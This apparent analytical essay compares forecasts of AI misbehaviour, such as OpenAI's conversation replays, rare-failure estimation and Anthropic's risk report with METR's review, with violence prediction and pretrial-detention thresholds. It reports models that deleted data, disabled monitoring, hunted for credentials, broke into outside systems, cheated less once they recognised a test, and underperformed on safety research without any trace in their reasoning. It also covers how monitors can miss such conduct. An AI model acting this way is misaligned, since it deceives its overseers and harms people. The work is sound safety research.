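Outsiders can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's own data, and the simulation picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. Williams and colleagues call WildChat informative. It is better than nothing, but an outside auditor using it this way could easily pick the wrong model.

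### Whether the model can tell

A simulation is more trustworthy if the model can't distinguish it from real use. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classes the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The chain of thought mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
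| The chain of thought considers grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The researchers got the near-100% figure in the top row by showing finished conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking it to classify them. The figure shows that the tests are easy to recognize, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but not that the model always noticed while it was working. The other two rows are better evidence of what the model was considering at the time, and in both, the result for the simulation is close to the result for real use.

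Another developer has adopted a similar check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested, both in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The developer thinks this habit may help the model resist jailbreaks.

### Forecasts for coding agents

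Simulating an agent is much harder than simulating a chat. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the result of each call depends on files and servers that have changed since the task was first run. The developer could let the unreleased model act on live systems, but then the model might cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent, such as deleting data or leaking secrets.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown the real and simulated continuations and had to identify the real one. At first it picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool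 responses, and read-only network access. The judge now picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, a stronger model might detect differences that this judge missed.

The best evidence that such forecasts work for agents comes from the system card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severe misaligned actions than GPT-5.5, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without asking. When staff began using the model, OpenAI's monitoring found increases "of similar magnitude". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model exceeded its instructions or lied far more than its predecessor. However, the forecast was made easier because some of the tasks OpenAI replayed to make it came from a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

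In the same card, OpenAI says it could not fairly compare its published forecasts of how GPT-5.5 would behave in ChatGPT with the results, because it had since changed its simulation too much. Skipping this check is a serious lapse, since checking forecasts after release distinguishes this method from older tests. OpenAI promised to prioritize the check in future.

OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on replays of the 54,218 coding tasks described earlier, and the monitor flagged severe misbehavior about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Milder flags also fell, from 19.5% of tasks to 13.6%, although GPT-6 Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. The difference in severe flags is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing two simulations is also more reliable than comparing a simulation with real use, because simulator flaws that affect both models equally tend to cancel out.

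OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original work, so evaluation awareness may not have affected both models equally. When OpenAI set aside the tasks where either model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that awareness the models write down doesn't explain most of the improvement. But the monitor judges misbehavior largely from the chain of thought, and GPT-6 Astra's reveals less than its predecessor's, so part of the improvement could be misbehavior that the monitor missed.

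OpenAI considers another figure more informative about evaluation awareness: the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. That view is hard to accept, because the figure measures whether GPT-5.6 Sol could tell the two apart, not whether GPT-6 Astra could. OpenAI published the card on the day of the release, too early to check the forecast against public use, and none of the updates it listed through 29 September adds such a check.

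### Whether a model can be tested apart from its system

Some researchers think that tests of a model alone can't support conclusions about how it will behave in a product. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the argument as a formula:

behavior in use = f(model, scaffolding, context)

Scaffolding is everything the developer builds around the model, including its instructions, memory, tools and interface. Context covers the users, the kind of task and whoever supervises the work. If a test varies only the model, the result carries over to real use only when the scaffolding and context stay the same or don't affect its behavior.

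For example, a hospital might use the same model in two systems. In one, the model directly answers a doctor's question about a drug interaction. In the other, the software makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Both systems use the same weights, so no test of the model alone could show that one system is safer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders examine 16 well-known benchmarks, and none measured whether a model helps users check its answers. They also tried four kinds of scaffolding on three models, in 180 conversations. Instructions to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on this behavior from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. The same instructions made no difference to GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 whatever the scaffolding. A developer therefore can't assume that scaffolding which improves one model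 will improve another.

Critics could reply that tests of the model alone are cheap, repeatable and comparable across companies, whereas every product is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that comparability is of little use if the tests measure the wrong thing, and suggest that testers agree on a few standard kinds of scaffolding and report which they used. Another objection is that companies already measure their products in use. The researchers reply that companies mostly track things like clicks and completed tasks, which show whether a product serves the company. That is true of many companies, but OpenAI's check after release measures misbehavior directly.

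The argument is sound, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. Helping users check answers is also fairly different from the misbehavior that would lead a developer to withhold a model. The errors in OpenAI's simulation are stronger evidence, because the same weights given the same messages misbehaved at quite different rates when the surrounding software changed. OpenAI's simulated office tasks are also stronger evidence, because instructions on when to ask the user before acting helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than GPT-6 Astra.

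In those office tasks, GPT-6 Astra had fewer misaligned outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without the instructions, so a test of the model alone, without them, would have ranked the two correctly. A ranking can stay the same when the scaffolding changes, even if the rates change. But it can reverse when the task changes, as it did for the same two models between the honeypot test and AISI's hacking exercise.

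A forecast applies to a model in a particular product and has to be redone when the product changes. On 29 September OpenAI updated GPT-6 Astra's system card with a section on dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. The forecast from early September was based on programming tasks inside OpenAI, so it is a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it runs all day for members of the public.

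### How this compares with predictions about people

Comparing the simulation's 92% with the 41% of people flagged by violence tools who later became violent is unfair to the tools, because they have to predict which individuals will be violent. The simulation only estimates how often a fault will occur across a very large number of replies, much as an insurer can estimate the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn. Nobody has a positive predictive value for tests of whole models. To calculate one, developers would have to flag many models as dangerous and then release them anyway.

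Comparing predicted frequencies with observed ones is fairer. The MacArthur team's predictions were off by a factor of 1.8 for high-risk patients and 9 for low-risk patients. OpenAI's median error, a factor of 1.5, looks somewhat better, but its worst, a factor of 21, looks worse. Two groups of patients are a small basis for comparison, however. Researchers who study tools for predicting violence seldom report such figures.

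Tools for predicting violence and the simulation are also roughly comparable at ranking. The best-studied violence tools rate a violent person as higher risk than a nonviolent one 64% to 72% of the time. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between a model and its predecessor, the simulation correctly predicted which had the higher rate 84% of the time across all 20 categories. But that figure comes from only three pairs of models, all made and tested by the same company.

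OpenAI uses the same grader to make its forecast and to check it. If the grader overlooks some kind of lie, that lie is missing from both the predicted and the measured rates, and the forecast still looks accurate. Studies of violence check predictions against criminal records, which are incomplete but don't depend on the tool that made the prediction.

The outcomes also differ in seriousness. Violence tools are meant to predict the harm people fear, while many of the simulation's categories are closer to nuisances, such as asking for needless confirmation. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. An attack on a software project could be rarer than that and still do far more damage than all the calculator hacking in ChatGPT.

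## What can tests say about misbehavior that is rare or hidden?

A model can pass every test and still be dangerous. The misbehavior may be too rare to turn up in testing, or the model may behave better in tests than in use. Running more tests helps a good deal when misbehavior is rare, but much less when the model hides it.

### What it means to find no failures

Suppose a developer runs a model 100,000 times and never sees it attack another computer. The true rate of attacks could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible rate after n trials without a failure at about 3 ÷ n.

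Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of n clean trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a failure rate is implausible if it would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest plausible rate, p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

If customers use the model ten million times a day, 3 in 100,000 comes to 300 attacks a day. The developer would need 30 million clean trials to bring that limit down to one a day. The limit isn't a best guess of the true rate, which may well be zero, but the developer can't confirm that from the clean record alone. A fault that never appeared in OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks could still occur in about one task in 18,000.

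The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If all 100,000 runs use the same prompt, they provide little evidence about other prompts. A model that misbehaves at one step in 10,000 will do so in about 10% of tasks that take 1,000 steps, so testing it on short tasks will underestimate the risk in long ones. For example, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the persistence of a model trained for long-running work gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and limited use inside the company revealed failures that the tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group.

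Anthropic's search of its own records shows how rare serious incidents can be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three cases where Claude had broken into real outside systems, and a fourth was later found in transcripts the scan had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

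Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million. A random sample of 100,000 transcripts would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of including any of them. But all four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Within the first 141,000 transcripts, the rate was about one in 47,000. A developer who knows which situations are dangerous can therefore learn much more from the same number of trials, although this developer apparently didn't know which they were until afterwards.

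### Extrapolating to rarer failures

One way to estimate a failure rate that is too low to observe directly is to deliberately make the failure more common, then correct the estimate for that increase. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using five small open models and 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details.

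They first showed that trying each request once is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when given one try at each, but with 10,000 tries it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% with one try but reached 64% with 10,000, so the difference between the models appeared only with repeated tries.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore created an altered version of each model by adjusting its internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from the altered version and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

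estimated rate = average of [1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0] × (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives one half the time. Five hundred answers from the original would probably include no harmful ones. Five hundred from the altered version would include about 250, each 5,000 times more likely than it would be from the original. Dividing 250 by 5,000, and then by the 500 tries, gives the original's rate of 1 in 10,000. In practice this ratio varies from answer to answer, which makes the estimate noisier. The method still matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

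Another approach is to find a pattern among the riskiest prompts in a test and extend it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each prompt would produce a particular kind of bad answer. As the number of prompts grows, the highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the bad answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce the bad answer about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The researchers fitted this kind of curve to the ten highest probabilities in each test.

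In one study that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is useful to a developer who would otherwise have no estimate. But across all the settings tested, forecasts for the single worst prompt came within a factor of ten only 72% of the time, and the average error was about 50-fold, so some errors must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they more often overstated the risk, which is the safer error.

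The grader that decides what counts as a failure limits both methods. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and a model answers each request 10,000 times, the grader will flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests even if the model never gives a harmful one. The grader that Angell and colleagues used was probably more accurate, because it flagged answers to only 18% of the requests when they tested another model, Olmo-3-7B. But nobody can measure a rate much lower than the grader's error rate without checking the flagged answers some other way.

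A more serious limit is that the test prompts have to resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume this, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Neither method would have given much warning of Claude's break-ins if the prompts had included nothing like a hacking test with a live connection, because there would have been no pattern to extrapolate. Both methods also rely on the model behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested.

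### Models that recognize a test

Developers have worried for some time that evaluation awareness makes test results look too good. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo, a group that studies deception by AI models, on o3 and o4-mini, two models now long out of date. After the researchers taught the models principles against covert action, covert actions fell about 30-fold. But the models often realized that their alignment was being tested, so it was hard to tell how much of the improvement would last outside the tests.

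The problem of models recognizing tests seems to be getting worse. OpenAI found more written signs of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, and more still in GPT-6.2 Astra. These counts are a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. They also don't show that awareness changed what the models did.

Better evidence on that point comes from an Anthropic experiment that Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, including cheating. This model cheated much less on a coding test when the instructions presented the exercise as a test for cheating. Its written reasoning often included the explanation that it was holding back because the test rewarded honesty. The same change of wording made little difference to the model before the extra training. The experiment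 shows that a model can cheat in general and still behave well on a test designed to catch cheating. Because Anthropic produced this behavior deliberately, the experiment can't show how common it is in ordinary models.

Believing it is in a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, and a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack ones it would otherwise leave alone. GPT-6 Astra may have carried out its attacks in AISI's simulation for the same reason.

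Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's live-internet exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training may explain the improvement, in which case the newer models are probably safer to release. But if they behaved better because they recognized the test, their better scores would be very weak evidence that they are safer. Tests that are harder to recognize, such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations, are the most promising way to find out which explanation is right.

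### Covert underperformance

A model can also hide its abilities by secretly performing worse than it could, which is often called sandbagging. This matters for safety because developers use tests of ability to decide how closely to guard a model, and they increasingly rely on models to do safety research.

OpenAI has studied whether the stated purpose of a task affects how well a model does it. The model completed about 10% of the items on the grading checklist when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research on making AI more capable. In most cases the model's written reasoning contained no decision to hold back.

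The wording may have changed what the model treated as a good answer, or the model may have learned from its training data that safety papers are less technical, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it was sabotaging safety research. But the cause hardly matters to someone relying on the work, because more than a third of what the model could do was missing. The result also counts against monitoring that relies on reading a model's reasoning, since there was usually nothing in the reasoning that revealed the problem. Comparing the two descriptions of the task revealed the gap, and a developer who had tried only one of them would have had no reason to suspect it.

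### Why a clean result is worth less than a bad one

When dangerous models hide their misbehavior, a test misses more of them, which mainly makes a clean result weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and has a test that wrongly flags 5% of safe models. The table shows the results of two versions of the test on 1,000 such models. One version catches 90% of the dangerous models, while the other catches only 30% because most of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well.

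| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Dangerous models cleared | 10 | 70 |
| Safe models flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Safe models cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Probability of danger after a flag | 67% | 40% |
| Probability of danger after a clean result | 1% | 8% |

A clean result on the better test lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. A clean result on the worse test lowers it only to about 8%, so the developer learns almost nothing. A flag from the worse test still raises the probability to 40%. A dangerous model that recognizes the test can also fake a clean result, while a bad result is hard to fake.

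Adding tests doesn't necessarily solve this. If ten tests each catch 30% of dangerous models independently, together they catch 97%. But if the same models recognize all ten as tests and behave well during them, the ten together catch little more than 30%. False alarms can also accumulate. If each test independently flags 5% of safe models by mistake, about 40% of safe models will fail at least one. Retraining a model on a test it failed can also lower the share of dangerous models that the test catches, if the model learns to pass without becoming safer.

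Bad results don't always deserve this much trust. If safe models attack targets because they think the targets are fake, the false-alarm rate rises. At a rate of 30%, safe and dangerous models would fail the worse test equally often, so a flag from it would be no evidence of danger. Developers also have an interest in explaining bad results away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress it later walked back, called Claude's break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". A misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real computers, but a well-aligned model might still have noticed and stopped.

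This suggests giving AISI's 60 attacks more weight than GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's honeypot test, although the difference is smaller because the model suspected that AISI's environment was simulated. It also makes OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra easier to defend than a decision to release it on equally thin evidence would have been.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

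Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the fullest attempt to reason from such evidence to a conclusion about danger. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one known only as Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. One of its three main parts, on misalignment, is essentially a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

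Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code, or in training data, that would help a later misaligned model. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. Or it could undermine research at other AI companies, or decisions in major governments. For each kind of misalignment that might lead down these pathways, Anthropic breaks the risk into three factors:

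risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

It then distinguishes faults it already knows about from severe ones it may have missed. Among the unknown faults, "pervasive" ones would appear across a wide range of situations, so training or testing should reveal them. "Context-dependent" ones need conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic's estimates are in words, not numbers:

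| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm | Chance of preventing the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate estimate | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate estimate | Low | Likely |

Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's testing and monitoring. If the claim is true, the absence of visible plotting is good evidence that the models aren't plotting. Anthropic concedes that if it is false, many of the other claims fail too. Its evidence for the claim is that the models are bad at complicated reasoning without written notes, at keeping incriminating thoughts out of those notes, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to misbehave.

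Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize. This circularity is hard to escape completely. Anthropic has some evidence from models it deliberately trained to be misaligned, whose misbehavior was easy to notice. That is reassuring about crude misalignment but less so about subtle misalignment.

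Mowshowitz also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because it could appear whenever the model is confident that nobody is testing it. Tests would then miss a fault that is common in use. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for a classification that treats context-dependent faults as narrow.

The formula is sound but easy to misuse, because the third factor depends on the first. Suppose Anthropic normally prevents 90% of the harm from faults it knows about. A severe fault that had escaped all its tests would probably escape its monitoring more often too. If the company prevented only 20% of the harm in that case, 80% would get through instead of 10%, and the risk would be eight times as high as the usual 90% figure would suggest. Anthropic partly allows for this by calling prevention only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive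 misalignment, though Mowshowitz thinks even that is too generous.

For many of the pathways, Anthropic argues that a model would have to try repeatedly, that the company would be watching during some attempts, and that noticing one would be enough to respond. This is reasonable if the attempts are independent, but not if the model fools the monitors the same way each time. Mowshowitz adds that a dangerous attempt might look like the minor misbehavior that developers already see and tolerate. He also points out that Anthropic did not notice Claude's break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, which is probably the strongest evidence against assuming that the company would notice.

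Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated it "very low, but not fully negligible" the year before. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because of the recent security incidents. Mowshowitz is inclined to say "medium". Without agreed definitions of these words, it is hard to tell how much Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree.

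### METR's review

In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models had limited abilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

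The last point is the most damaging. If Anthropic's methods would have produced a "low" rating even for a dangerous model, the rating is like a clean result from the worse test in the table and should hardly change anyone's mind about the risk. That doesn't mean the risk was high, and METR didn't think it was.

METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who read only that version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

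Limited ability is a better reason for confidence than good behavior in tests, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whether or not it is honest. But tests may not reliably show that a model lacks the ability, because the model may covertly underperform and because the tests are becoming too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

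By November METR had also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it much more access to private data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. That threshold concerns the speed of research, not a model's ability to deceive its developer, but METR's assessment suggests that the abilities it was relying on to be limited were growing quickly. Anthropic may have trouble measuring this growth. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models'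 abilities.

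## How likely must the harm be before acting is justified?

Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but a low risk can still justify acting, depending on how much harm the action itself would do. A 1% chance that a suitcase contains a bomb is plenty of reason to clear a train station, but a 1% chance that its owner will one day kill someone is not nearly enough to imprison him.

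### The risk threshold

Suppose that a harm of size H will happen with probability p if nobody does anything. A preventive measure costs C whether or not the forecast is right, and it averts a fraction e of the harm. Doing nothing costs pH on average. Taking the measure costs C, plus the harm that still gets through, which is (1 − e)pH on average. The measure is worth taking when it is the cheaper option:

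C + (1 − e)pH < pH

Rearranging this gives the risk threshold:

p > C ÷ (e × H)

If the threshold is above 100%, the measure isn't worth taking even against a harm that is certain to happen. If the harm could happen several times, p becomes the expected number of times it happens.

Wheeler, in *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, reasons in the same way about a defendant with a 30% chance of committing a crime before trial. He supposes that the crime would cost society $10,000 and that holding the defendant for 90 days would cost $4,700. The expected cost of releasing him is $3,000, which is less than the cost of holding him, so he should go free. If detention would certainly prevent the crime, it is justified only when the chance of the crime is above 47%. Wheeler leaves out the defendant's own losses, such as lost wages, which would raise that threshold.

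People often set a threshold by comparing only the losses from the two possible errors. If a false alarm causes a loss of F and a miss causes a loss of M, acting is better when p is above F ÷ (F + M). This agrees with the formula above as long as M is the net loss from a miss. F is then C, the burden of the measure, and M is eH − C, because the decision-maker loses protection of eH but avoids the burden. The threshold becomes C ÷ (C + eH − C), which is C ÷ (eH).

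Failing to restrain a dangerous person should count as a loss of eH − C, because restraining them would also have imposed C. Counting the loss as all of eH lowers the threshold from C ÷ eH to C ÷ (C + eH). The difference is small when C is small relative to eH. If eH is 100 and C is 1, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.99%, but if C is 50, it falls from 50% to 33%. Wheeler objects to setting bail thresholds this way, since people in jail lose their jobs and health whether or not they would have committed a crime.

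### Blackstone's ratio

The best-known comparison of errors comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, list other ratios jurists have proposed. Matthew Hale's five to one implies a threshold of 83%, and John Fortescue's twenty to one implies 95%. American judges often quote Blackstone, but according to Pi and colleagues they have always refused to read his ratio to a jury when defense lawyers asked.

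Courts that require a 91% probability of guilt will not necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict. DeKay (1996) points out in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that the ratio of errors also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them apart. Suppose that 900 defendants each have a 92% probability of guilt and another 100 each have a 10% probability. A jury with a 91% threshold convicts the 900, of whom 72 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom 10 are guilty. The jury followed the rule, yet it convicted about seven innocent people for every guilty one it acquitted. Blackstone's ratio therefore makes more sense as a statement of how bad each error is than as a target for how often each should happen.

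It also suits punishment better than prevention. If a guilty man deserves his sentence, a court can reasonably leave his suffering out of the harms it weighs. A man in preventive detention is not being punished, so his suffering counts even if he is dangerous. The threshold for prevention therefore has to include C in every case.

The number ten in Blackstone's ratio isn't special either. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) traces the prominence of Blackstone's principle to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and finds no compelling justification for it today. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012) would replace the ratio with a comparison between an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted and the risk of being a victim of crime. Whether or not these proposals are right for criminal trials, a ratio that people chose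 with execution in mind is a poor guide to postponing a software release.

### How bad is a month in jail?

Mayson's parity principle requires the same threshold for defendants as for everyone else, but leaves open what that threshold should be. Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to work it out in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, starting from existing law. *Salerno* allows detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty, and they read this as a cost-benefit test. Because the law presumes that defendants are innocent, they counted a detainee's suffering in full.

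The difficulty is finding a unit that fits both jail and crime. Economists often ask people how much they would pay to avoid a harm, but a rich person can pay more than a poor one. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to compare jail with crime directly, imagining that either could happen to them. Stevenson describes the survey in a podcast, University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*:

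1. Respondents listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime.
2. They chose between two options, such as a month in jail and being burgled.
3. The researchers then changed the length of time. Someone who preferred a month in jail to a burglary might have to consider a year.
4. Finally, respondents said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime.

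Carter (2021), in *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention*, reproduces the spread of answers:

| Time in jail as bad as the crime | Burglary | Robbery | Serious assault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th percentile | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day |
| 25th percentile | 5 hours | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Median | 1 day | 3 days | 1 month |
| 75th percentile | 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| 90th percentile | 2 months | 1 month | 3.5 years |

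By the median answers, holding someone for a month is worthwhile only if it prevents a serious assault, ten robberies or 30 burglaries. For assault, C equals H, so the threshold is 100%. A shorter detention has a lower threshold, but the danger must also be more immediate. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson say that two weeks in jail might be justified for someone with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time.

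No existing tool can pick out such people. Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of one widely used tool, in which even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for a violent offense within a month. The state would have to hold forty of these people for a month each to prevent one violent offense. If that offense is a serious assault, detention does forty times as much harm as it prevents. American jails still hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day, though many may be there only because they can't afford bail.

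Stevenson and Mayson suspect that officials and the public give detainees' suffering less weight than crime victims' suffering. By their figures, holding the high-risk group would be justified only if one valued a month of a detainee's life at no more than a fortieth of what the median respondent thought it was worth.

### Objections to the survey

Some people will reject the exercise because they think the state may not trade one person's liberty for another's safety. People who accept that trade can still question the numbers.

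The 2.5% figure is a rearrest rate, and many violent crimes don't lead to an arrest. But even if only one offense in four led to an arrest, the true risk would be 10%, and the state would still have to hold ten people to prevent one offense.

A more serious problem is that the survey in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* covers only three crimes and leaves out murder, rape and domestic violence, the crimes people most want detention to prevent. The paper's reason is that it isn't meaningful to ask how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered, since nearly everyone would accept a lifetime. If being murdered is as bad as 50 years in jail, holding someone for a month is justified when it prevents at least a one in 600 chance of a murder. Few defendants are likely to pose even that much risk in a single month, but the survey can't guide a judge who has good evidence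 of a threat to kill.

Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. A tenth of them thought a serious assault was at least as bad as 3.5 years in jail. For them, the threshold for a month's detention is about 2.4%, so detaining the high-risk group would be barely worthwhile. Using the average instead wouldn't resolve this. Averaging the months of jail that equal one assault gives most weight to people who dread assault, while averaging the assaults that equal one month of jail gives most weight to people who dread jail. The median is a reasonable choice because it avoids that problem, but a policy based on it will still seem badly wrong to many people.

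Respondents may also be poor at imagining jail. Carter says that the researchers asked them to imagine the worst consequences, although this applied to crime as well as to jail. Nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and their median answers were almost the same as everyone else's, which is reassuring. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson and Mayson concede that the method leaves out indirect harm, such as the fear that crime spreads in a neighborhood or the effect of a parent's detention on a child. Their co-authors on that article, Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, had separately developed the same method and found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender.

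None of this is nearly enough to close a fortyfold gap for the typical member of the high-risk group, unless the tool misses a large risk of the worst crimes. The survey is good evidence that the United States detains far too many people as dangerous if the purpose is to reduce total harm, but it is weaker evidence that almost nobody is dangerous enough to detain.

### A worked example for a model

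Nobody has asked the public how many weeks without a new AI model are as bad as a cyberattack on a hospital, so the figures below are invented. They cover three measures a developer could take against a model that might cause 1,000 units of harm. The last three columns show each measure's net value, which is the expected harm it averts minus the loss it causes.

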